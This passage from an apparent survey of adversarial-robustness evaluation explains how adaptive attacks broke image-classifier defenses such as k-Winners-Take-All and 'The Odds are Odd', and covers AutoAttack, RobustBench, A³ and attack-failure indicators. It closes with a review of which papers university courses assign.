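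Many earlier evaluations, such as those of defensive distillation, had failed because their loss was hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues describe a separate, deeper problem, in which the loss is a poor measure of the attack's success. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can reach the highest possible value without producing an adversarial example.

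Their clearest example comes from asymmetrical adversarial training, a defense they had expected to survive because its authors seemed to have done everything right. It trains one detector $h_i$ for each class $i$. In one version, the model predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the input if that score is below a threshold. Its authors attacked an image of true class $y$ by maximizing

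$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x').$$

The formula omits the score of the right class, so the attack can raise every score together without changing the prediction. It looks reasonable because a wrong class needs a high score to be predicted.

Suppose there are three classes, the image shows a cat, and the model rejects any input whose top score is below 2. For simplicity, the budget allows only two changes, A and B. The margin in the last column is the highest wrong-class score minus the cat score.

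| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Prediction | Loss $L$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 4 | 1 | 0 | cat | 1 | −3 |
| Change A | 7 | 4 | 3 | cat | **4** | −3 |
| Change B | 2 | 3 | 0 | dog | 3 | **1** |

A perfect optimizer picks change A because its loss of 4 is the highest, but the model still outputs "cat". The evaluator records a failed attack, even though change B was also within the budget and would have made the model output "dog". An attack that maximizes the margin picks B, because the margin is positive exactly when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one.

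Several of the usual checks would miss this. The gradients are accurate, and doubling the steps or restarting from another point leads back to A. An unbounded attack might expose the problem, because the optimizer could keep raising all three scores indefinitely without changing the answer.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced the loss with one that first raises the target class's score above all the others, then raises it further so that the detector accepts the input. They targeted each wrong class in turn and reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. In the defense's other version, a separate classifier makes the prediction and only the detector for that class can reject it. The original attack could use its perturbation budget on the truck detector while the classifier predicted "dog". Correcting this flaw reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

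They think these figures are close to the true robustness. The defense is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking, and running the attack with 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three models, but Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of their predicted probabilities. If two models give "dog" a probability of 0.6 and the third is certain the image is a cat, the vote is "dog" while the average favors "cat". They knew about the mismatch but tried the attack anyway because it was easy, and it reduced accuracy to 1.5%. A successful attack is valid even if its loss is crude, but the loss needs scrutiny when an attack fails and someone wants to treat the failure as evidence of robustness.

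### k-Winners-Take-All: a gradient destroyed on purpose

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately hid their network's gradients, which most of the defenses broken in 2018 had done by accident. They knew the 2018 results and argued that those defenses had failed because an attacker could still approximate the hidden gradient, so they designed their network to leave no gradient that could be approximated.

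The defense changes only the activation function, the operation a network applies to the output of each layer. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. The k-Winners-Take-All function (k-WTA) keeps the $k$ largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. In the strongest version, $k$ was a tenth of the layer's size.

Suppose a layer outputs 3.00, 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50, and $k = 2$, so only the first two values are kept. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 2.01, the third replaces the second. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 5 and the third by −5, their contribution jumps from 10 to about −10. A deep network has many such layers, so even a tiny change to the image usually causes a jump somewhere, and the gradient describes only the small smooth region between jumps.

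Xiao and colleagues argued that the network could still learn because the jumps are much sparser when the weights change than when the image does. They knew of no smooth approximation that would let an attacker use BPDA. Even if one existed, they expected its errors to build up from layer to layer until the attack failed.

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, Xiao and colleagues' attacks reduced an ordinary ReLU network to 0% accuracy and a k-WTA network to 13.1%. With adversarial training, the figures were 43.6% and 50.7% (Tramèr and colleagues quote the second as 50.0%). Xiao and colleagues also checked for one of the 2018 warning signs, a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. They transferred adversarial examples from other networks, including a separately trained copy of the defended one, but the direct gradient attacks did better.

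Tramèr and colleagues thought this check was too easy to pass. Two copies of a network trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally, so adversarial examples made on one often fail on the other. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they cannot refute a claim of about 50% robust accuracy. Nobody had tried black-box attacks that query the defended model directly. The original attacks had also used only 20 to 40 steps with no restarts, and the paper did not plot accuracy against budget.

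They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down without steadily improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. To see why, they plotted the loss along a random direction from an image, changing the input by at most 0.1%. The plot showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so a gradient taken on one stretch gives no information about the next.

This suggested measuring the slope over a wider region. The attacker adds random noise $\delta$ to the image, subtracts the same noise from it, and compares the two losses. Over many draws, the directions that tend to raise the loss stand out from the jumps. In its standard form, with $M/2$ pairs of noisy images and noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate is

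$$g(x) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2 M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \big[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j.$$

(The formula printed in the full paper averages gradients instead of comparing losses. This doesn't match the description in the text, which says the attack uses finite differences, and is probably a slip.)

With 20,000 noisy images per step and 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0% for the plain k-WTA network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack used two million noisy images for each image attacked, which the threat model allows. Adversarial training with ordinary ReLU units had kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' own tests, so adding k-WTA, which had appeared to help, actually removed almost all of the robustness that adversarial training provides.

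### "The Odds are Odd": the right technique on the wrong objective

The second case is a detector whose authors did test a defense-aware attack. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, observed that adversarial examples are often fragile. If someone adds random noise to one, the model's scores tend to drift back toward the true class. For an input that the model labels $y$, their test measures how much of its lead over another class $i$ the label loses under noise:

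$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\big(z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big)}_{\text{lead without noise}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_y - z(x+\delta)_i\big]}_{\text{average lead with noise}}.$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits. The detector raises an alarm if the loss is unusually large for any class $i$. It caught 99% of ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false-alarm rate under 1%.

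Because the detector is random, Roth and colleagues attacked it with the method Carlini and Wagner had used against the dropout detector in 2017. At each step, they averaged the attacker's usual loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detector still caught 71.4% of the adversarial images, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. The team also tried other attacks, including one that sent gradients through the statistical test itself, and reported that the 2017 method worked best.

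Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a problem in these results, so they examined the two halves of the formula separately. To illustrate what they found with invented numbers, suppose the detector raises an alarm when the label loses more than 3 points of its lead.

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Loss of lead | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 6 | 5 | 1 | no |
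| Smallest change that fools the model | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 | yes |
| PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | yes |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 32 | 8 | yes |
| Attack that copies a natural image's logits | 6 | 5 | 1 | no |

An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes it back. PGD keeps raising the model's confidence in the wrong answer until its lead over the other classes is abnormally large. Averaging over noise makes the wrong answer harder for noise to change but still favors excessive confidence, so the detector still flags the image. The usual loss is therefore inconsistent for this defense, because past a certain point a higher loss makes detection more likely.

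A successful attack has to look ordinary on both counts. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and minimized

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the altered image had nearly the same logits as a real member of the wrong class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. A more expensive version of the defense, which used ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. They then averaged the new objective over noise, and detection fell to 0%, below the rate of false alarms on natural images. Averaging had been the right technique from the start, but it had to go with a different loss.

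Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had already reached the same conclusion in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (July 2019). Their attack matched an image's logits to the average logits of the target class, with and without noise, and the detector caught at most 2.2% of the adversarial images at a 5% false-alarm rate. When they repeated the attack that Roth and colleagues had suggested, the detector still caught between 49% and 88% at the same false-alarm rate, depending on the amount of noise.

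Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the defense. They trained a new detector on the logits of their own adversarial examples, and it caught 62.7% of them. An attack aimed at the new detector reduced that to 1.7%. After repeated training against such attacks, the detection rate was still only 2.9%. This makes it unlikely that the original detector failed only because its threshold or statistical test was poorly chosen.

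### A paper written as a lesson

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses "for illustrative and pedagogical purposes", according to the first version of their abstract, posted in February 2020, and they describe the full paper as a tutorial. Each evaluation explains how the defense works and why it is in the study, then presents the first hypotheses and experiments, the final attack, the lessons and some exercises. They encourage readers to stop after the description and think about how they would attack the defense.

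They say each account follows the order in which they worked, and they leave in the ideas that failed. One defense trained its network with a new loss, and the logits looked odd, with the largest near 0 and the others near −200. This reminded them of defensive distillation, so they tried the 2016 remedy of dividing the logits by a constant. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. They then noticed that the network classifies an input by which of ten fixed target points is closest to its output. An attack that moved the output directly toward a wrong target brought accuracy below 0.5%.

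The attack on "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" searched along a line, at first by testing 1,000 evenly spaced points. This was slow, and it sometimes missed the right point, which could lie less than a ten-thousandth of the way along the line. A binary search fixed both problems. A student who saw only the binary search would not know why it was needed.

Some exercises are questions the paper leaves open. One is whether k-WTA has a smooth approximation after all, which would allow a direct gradient attack. Another is how well the noise detector would work on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are much harder to copy.

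In the conference version, Tramèr and colleagues had room in the main text for only a short summary of each defense, so they moved the full accounts to an appendix. One NeurIPS reviewer found it hard to see from the main text how the attacks had been developed, and said the supplementary material made this much clearer. A course that assigns only the main text gives students the thirteen results but very little of the reasoning behind them.

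### Method, tools and automation

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the failures were "methodological rather than technical". Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques in 2018, but two years later the tools for a proper evaluation were all available. The only exception was the attack that completed the break of ensemble diversity, which did not exist when that defense was published, but better-tuned PGD had already reduced the defense's accuracy to 7%.

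Some evaluations had missed warning signs that were already public. The error-correcting codes paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same grey, and cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. The attack on the speech detector often failed even with no limit on distortion, which Tramèr and colleagues took as proof of an error in the attack.

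A NeurIPS reviewer counted the lack of new techniques as a weakness of the study, noted how many defenses had fallen to better-tuned PGD, and asked how many of the thirteen had needed a tailored attack. Ensemble diversity needed almost no tailoring, and EMPIR needed little. But the noise detector and the asymmetrical defense required someone to work out what a successful attack would have to achieve, and running more steps on the old loss could not have replaced that work.

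This is why Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They support this with an informal "no-free-lunch" rule: for any attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it. The rule shows that no fixed attack is enough for every defense. But it doesn't cover a program that studies each new defense and writes an attack for it, and researchers have since tried to automate more of the work.

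"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" also advises against using its thirteen attacks as templates. Copying logits, which means giving an adversarial input the same logits as a clean input from another class, is tempting to reuse because it worked on several detectors and can be written in one line. The paper recommends running earlier attacks only as a sanity check, reporting those results in an appendix, and using attacks designed for the defense in the main evaluation.

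## 2020 to 2026: standard attack suites and tests of the attack itself

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, several of them using little more than PGD with better settings. Finding good settings takes time but no insight into the defense, so a program can do it even if adaptive attacks as a whole "cannot be automated". A month after their study appeared, Croce and Hein (2020) presented such a program, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could overestimate robustness, and they blamed the lack of a reliable test that didn't need tuning for each defense.

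### AutoAttack

The user gives AutoAttack a model, labeled images and a perturbation budget. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images where the earlier attacks failed, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

| Attack | How it searches | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD (APGD), cross-entropy loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD, DLR loss | the same, with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes |
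| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong classes |
| Square Attack | tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of each pixel's permitted range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if the loss rose in fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check, unless it already halved the step size then. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. This schedule lets the attack explore the permitted region with large steps before refining its best result with smaller ones.

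The second change concerns the loss. Cross-entropy produces a vanishing gradient when the logits are very large, as in defensive distillation. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y}{Z_{\text{1st}} - Z_{\text{3rd}}},$$

where $y$ is the right class, and $Z_{\text{1st}}$ and $Z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the right class has a logit of 6 and the next two have 4 and 1. The loss is −2/5, or −0.4. If a designer multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is −200/500, which is still −0.4.

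The new DLR loss contributed more than APGD's step-size rule. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. With the DLR loss, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%.

They then ran the whole AutoAttack suite on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

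Four of those models show why the suite needs different kinds of attack. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Model | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
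| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Attacks using the cross-entropy loss barely lowered the accuracy of the model from Atzmon and colleagues because nearly all the gradient entries were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. On k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), FAB found no adversarial examples, while the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the most effective. Together, the attacks reduced robust accuracy to 18.50%, far below the published 52.4% but well above what Tramèr and colleagues had reached with an attack built for the defense.

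For defenses with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. All nine randomized models they tested had lower robust accuracy than published, seven by more than 10 percentage points.

### RobustBench and its entry conditions

In October 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied on volunteers to attack the listed defenses, and too few did. RobustBench instead runs AutoAttack on every model and also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each by any method.

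The leaderboard excludes three kinds of model:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the input. An evaluator could attack them with BPDA, but somebody has to choose the stand-in for each defense.
- Models that make random choices when they classify. Averaging gradients often works but may not be enough, and the definition of robust accuracy changes when the answer varies from run to run.
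- Models that run an optimization loop on each input, because computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

Thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN would each break one of these rules. Croce and colleagues argue that such defenses usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with a proof. They acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them once a reliable standard test exists. An entry also needs a public paper and the trained model, though the maintainers may temporarily list a model as unverified if its designers have run AutoAttack themselves.

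The suite can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets all these conditions. Croce and colleagues noticed one of the 2018 warning signs on k-WTA, where the Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. Running the Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one cut accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the Square Attack lowers the gradient attacks' result by more than 0.2 points, and the leaderboard marks the entry as potentially unreliable.

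Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard's four tracks for bounded attacks, 98 of them for CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. The best of those 98 keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from about 66.6% for the leader in 2021. None of the CIFAR-10 entries counted is more recent than 2024. A high rank does not show that a training method is better, because, as *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out, the entries differ in network design, training budget and use of synthetic images.

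### Searching for an adaptive attack

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tried to automate some of the work of adapting attacks to each defense. They observed that experts mostly recombine familiar parts, and sorted these parts into three groups: attack algorithms with their settings, loss functions, and changes that make a network easier to attack. The third group includes BPDA with a choice of three substitute functions, and the removal of any layer whose input and output have the same size.

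The tool A³ first tries each change to the network and keeps whichever version gives the best attack on the real defense. It then tests 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination remains. Next it searches for a second attack using only the images on which the first attack failed, and then for a third.

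On ten of 24 models, A³ found adversarial examples for 3.0% to 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong, but the attacks A³ found typically ran twice as fast. On five adversarially trained models from RobustBench, A³ reduced robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than AutoAttack did. This supports using a fixed suite for such models.

The largest gain came on a detector by Stutz and colleagues. AutoAttack left it with 77.64% robust accuracy, and the detector's designers had reached 31.6% by combining their own handmade adaptive attack with black-box attacks. A³, which searches over known attack components, reached 39.54% with three attacks and 26.87% with eight, so only the eight-attack version beat the designers' result.

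Yao and colleagues also tested whether A³ could break k-WTA without the method Tramèr and colleagues had used against it, which estimates the gradient from many noisy copies of an image. A³ found another attack that reduced robust accuracy to 2.31%, compared with 5.40% for AutoAttack and 0.16% for the hand-designed attack. Against the detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", A³ reduced robust accuracy to 3.07% with a weak version of PGD, which worked because it did not make the model suspiciously confident.

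Using a default differentiable stand-in for BPDA can make a defense look much stronger than it is. Against thermometer encoding, an attack that used the identity function as the stand-in left the model with 18.5% accuracy, while one that used a small trained network left it with 3.7%. Against JPEG compression, the identity function worked best.

The search can take a long time. On an adversarially trained k-WTA network with a budget of 4/255, A³ with its usual time limit reduced robust accuracy to 63.56%, only slightly below AutoAttack's 64.91%. With a limit of 30 seconds per image for each attack, it reduced accuracy to 17.70%, but the search took nearly 26 hours and the attack another 38, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues claimed to automate only part of the process and expected people to keep inventing new kinds of attack. A newer benchmark, AutoAdvExBench,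 tests whether language models can write the attacks themselves.

### Six indicators that an attack has failed

A student whose attack fails needs to know why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns several of the older warning signs into measurements a program can compute, and pairs each with a remedy.

| Indicator | When it raises an alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
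| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later point that fails | return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimization | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the attack's total progress | more steps or larger ones |
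| Transfer failure | the result fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real defense | include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | a different loss |

Suppose an attack lowers its loss from 5.0 to 1.0 over a run, and the last ten steps lower it from 1.2 to 1.0. Those steps account for 0.2 of the 4.0-point decrease, or 5%, so the attack was still improving when it stopped.

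The third failure, silent success, had not been described before, and it was common. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. A student could run PGD correctly from any of them, find an adversarial example at step 60 and lose it by step 100. A few lines of code that save the best point fix this. Four years later, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which describes AttackBench, a benchmark of attack implementations, still presents keeping the best point as an improvement over many libraries.

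To save time, the student first tests ten images for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either problem makes a full run pointless. They then run the attack on all the images, check the next three indicators, apply the remedies and repeat. If no indicator explains the remaining failures, they try an unlimited attack on ten images.

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defenses, using 100 test images for each. At least one indicator flagged a problem in every original evaluation. Repairing the attacks lowered accuracy under attack from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 48% to 0% for ensemble diversity, and from 75% to 3% for a detector called deep neural rejection. No indicator flagged a problem with PGD on an ordinary network, where accuracy stayed at 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, where it stayed at 48%.

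The repaired attack left k-WTA with 9% robust accuracy. Two indicators were still active, so a better attack was probably available, and Tramèr and colleagues had already found one.

Pintor and colleagues were less convincing about six published models, most of them available through RobustBench. Versions of APGD with no limit on perturbation size failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. A³'s results support this conclusion for the detector by Stutz and colleagues, where the unlimited attack failed on all ten images. But for an adversarially trained model by Carmon and colleagues, where it failed on four of ten, A³ lowered AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy only from 59.53% to 59.51%, so an attack that fails without a limit may still work well within a small perturbation budget.

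A program can apply some of the remedies, such as adding steps or saving the best point, but Pintor and colleagues admit that building an attack around the whole defense, or replacing the attack's loss, is hard to automate.

### Planting adversarial examples for the attack to find

The indicators test for known causes of failure. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing the attack on a problem with a known answer. The defended model is modified so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and the original attack is then run to see whether it finds one. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on the 2020 re-evaluations.

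Take a model whose last layer is linear, as in most classifiers, and an image $x$. The evaluator:

1. draws random points well inside the permitted region around $x$ and others exactly at distance ε;
2. runs both sets through every layer of the defended model except the last;
3. trains a new last layer to answer "0" for $x$ and the inner points and "1" for the outer ones;
4. skips the image if the new layer cannot separate the two sets perfectly;
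5. runs the original attack on the modified model, starting from $x$.

The modified model outputs "0" for $x$ and "1" for each outer point, so every outer point is an adversarial example within the budget. The earlier layers are unchanged, so anything in them that hid the gradient still does. The evaluator also rescales the new layer to match the original range of logits, because some attacks fail only when logits are very large or very small. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

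A weak attack can pass an easy test, so the evaluator also measures how often random guessing succeeds with about as many tries. The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted examples. In one experiment, three attacks on the same defense left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test got harder, the first two attacks' test scores fell, while the third, which was the strongest, kept a perfect score.

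Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. This gives designers a lot of freedom to adjust the test until their attack passes. The comparison with random guessing is the main safeguard against this, so a report should always include it.

Detectors need two versions of the test, regular and inverted. The regular version plants examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely reacts to the modified problem. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find one. An attack that passes both must be taking the detector into account.

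The test flagged the original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses. Two of the thirteen had never been broken before. For a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04, missing the planted example 96% of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network updating during the attack. With that part frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The original attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, because it targeted only the classifier. A new attack that also imitated the internal values of a normal image scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

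Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used a sound attack incorrectly. It tried to change the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistake on images that were already misclassified. The test could not reveal this because the modified model always starts with the right answer. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

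All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so they cannot show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation. The improved attacks provide some evidence, because four of them still failed the test even though they had broken the defenses, probably because stronger attacks exist. A low score therefore weakens a claim that a defense is robust, but it does not invalidate an attack that succeeded. The test also needs redesigning for models without a linear last layer, and for some of them that may be impossible.

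### What a fixed suite can settle

The strongest argument for AutoAttack is that it catches ordinary mistakes. It would have corrected 13 published figures by more than 10 points without anyone reading the papers. It also runs the same attacks on every model, which avoids the unequal comparisons Carlini had complained about.

A fixed attack suite is not designed for the particular defense being tested. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with both cross-entropy and DLR losses on seven defenses. On the detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", robust accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. On defensive distillation, it was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. Running both versions is enough for these two defenses. But on a defense that combined JPEG compression with another layer that hides gradients, the two versions left robust accuracy at 51% and 70%, because APGD could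 attack only the undefended network and transfer the results. An attack that included both layers reduced it to 1%.

Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become "the minimal test for any new defense" and did not present it as the ultimate attack. Croce and colleagues defend the RobustBench leaderboard in a similar way. They exclude defenses that AutoAttack evaluates poorly, flag doubtful results, and invite adaptive attacks on every entry. They would also replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently did better with similar computation. They preferred a reliable leaderboard to one open to every defense. This answers the criticism of the leaderboard, but it doesn't help a student whose defense the rules exclude.

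Researchers sometimes treat AutoAttack, a minimum test, as the whole evaluation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist, including its call for adaptive attacks, and then presents AutoAttack as the field's response to that advice. AutoAttack supplies varied attacks and automatic settings, but its attacks are not designed around how a new defense works. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes it as the standard tool of the reference benchmark.

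More recently, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* to testing at a single perturbation budget, because one model may be more robust at a small budget and another at a larger one. When they varied the budget for the $L_2$ distance, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. They propose measuring how robustness changes across budgets, using sets of attacks that each look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. A program chooses the attacks and divides a fixed number of model queries among them.

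On 13 defenses not used to choose the attacks, these sets equaled or beat AutoAttack on 12 under $L_2$, using 4,000 queries per image where AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under $L_\infty$, they equaled or beat it on at most ten. The method also measures how close a small set of attacks comes to the best result from the whole collection. If every attack in the collection misses the same adversarial examples, this gap will look small but the robustness estimate will still be too high.

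### Purification defenses

The hardest cases for these tools are defenses that clean an image with a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise. The defense adds random noise to the input, removes it over many steps and classifies the result. It resembles PixelDefend but uses a much better generator. It is ineligible for RobustBench because it is random.

DiffPure, the best-known defense of this kind, was nevertheless evaluated with AutoAttack by its designers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questions that choice because DiffPure's gradients came from a numerical method that saves memory but depends on the accuracy of its solver. It also asks whether plain PGD would do better with the full gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) states that AutoAttack fails on these defenses and gives three causes: vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed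 to compute them, and the amount of randomness. Its attack computes the gradient in segments to save memory and adds a loss that measures how far the purifier's intermediate images stray from their expected course.

A more recent attack, DiffBreak (Kassis and colleagues, 2025), makes broad, smooth changes that a purifier has trouble distinguishing from the image itself. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of both standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack averaged over only 20 random draws. This result doesn't refute a claim of robustness within 8/255, because DiffBreak limits the change with a measure of visual similarity. TARO's own purifier did substantially better, both under DiffBreak and against examples transferred from a standard purifier. However, Kassis and colleagues designed DiffBreak for the earlier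 purifiers, so it isn't an adaptive attack on TARO.

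## 2018 to 2026: how university courses present the lesson

Few of the courses below require a textbook, so most students learn about this research from the papers and slides their instructor chooses. Whether they learn to test a defense against an attacker who knows how it works depends a good deal on which papers are on the schedule.

### Fifteen courses

Web searches for public syllabi and lecture slides found fifteen courses, taught between spring 2018 and fall 2026, whose materials show which papers students read or hear about. Twelve have reading lists. For the other three, the evidence is the slides from a single lecture. The sample is not representative, because it favors courses in English with open web pages and leaves out courses that list topics but not papers. Reading lists also don't record what instructors said in class.

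Six of the twelve lists include the 2018 attack paper, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security". Columbia University assigned it together with PGD in October 2021, under the shortened title "Obfuscated gradients not useful". It was required reading in *Topics in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2023 seminar at CISPA, a German security research center. CISPA's lecture course the following winter listed it as "highly recommended" supplementary reading. Chen (2020) listed it alongside Mądry and colleagues' paper in *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning*, a National Taiwan University course in which students chose which papers to critique. A University of Virginia class discussed it in the term it came out.

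The sixth course, *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* at Syracuse (Fioretto, 2021), oddly listed the 2018 study under the heading "Defensive Distillation", though distillation was not among the nine defenses in the study. One student was scheduled to present the study two days before another presented the distillation paper, and the class heard about the broken defenses before it had read one.

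Two of the reading lists that omit the attack paper include defenses it broke. Vakanski's *CS502 Adversarial Machine Learning Syllabus* (2020), at the University of Idaho, required the Defense-GAN paper. Li's *CS 562* (2022), at Illinois, assigned the paper on local intrinsic dimensionality. Li had coauthored that paper and had discussed the attack on it with WIRED. Both courses also listed defensive distillation and Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack on it, but neither listed a paper specifically about the failure of Defense-GAN or the local intrinsic dimensionality defense.

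The other four lists without it are the most recent: Oprea's *CY 4100* at Northeastern (2025), Barak's *CS 2881R* at Harvard (2025), the graduate seminar *IST 597* on trustworthy machine learning (2026), and Vasanta Chaganti's seminar at Swarthmore (fall 2026).

The three sets of slides are *Robustness* (Jeong, Tack and Kim), from a 2022 course at KAIST in South Korea; *Defenses against Evasion Attacks* (Vakanski, 2024), from a later Idaho course; and *Lecture 15* (Zhang, 2025), from an introductory machine learning course at Waterloo in Canada.

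| Course | Term | 2018 attack paper | 2019 guideline document | 2020 study of thirteen defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | spring 2018 | discussed in class | not yet written | not yet written |
| National Taiwan University | fall 2020 | listed | no | no |
| Idaho | fall 2020 | no | no | no |
| Syracuse | spring 2021 | main reading | not a main reading | not a main reading |
| Columbia | fall 2021 | assigned | no | no |
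| KAIST (slides) | 2022 | seven slides | in the references | no |
| Illinois | fall 2022 | no | no | no |
| CISPA seminar | summer 2023 | for everyone | no | extra, for presenters |
| CISPA lectures | winter 2023–24 | supplementary | no | no |
| Idaho (slides) | spring 2024 | one slide | no | no |
| Waterloo (slides) | summer 2025 | no | no | no |
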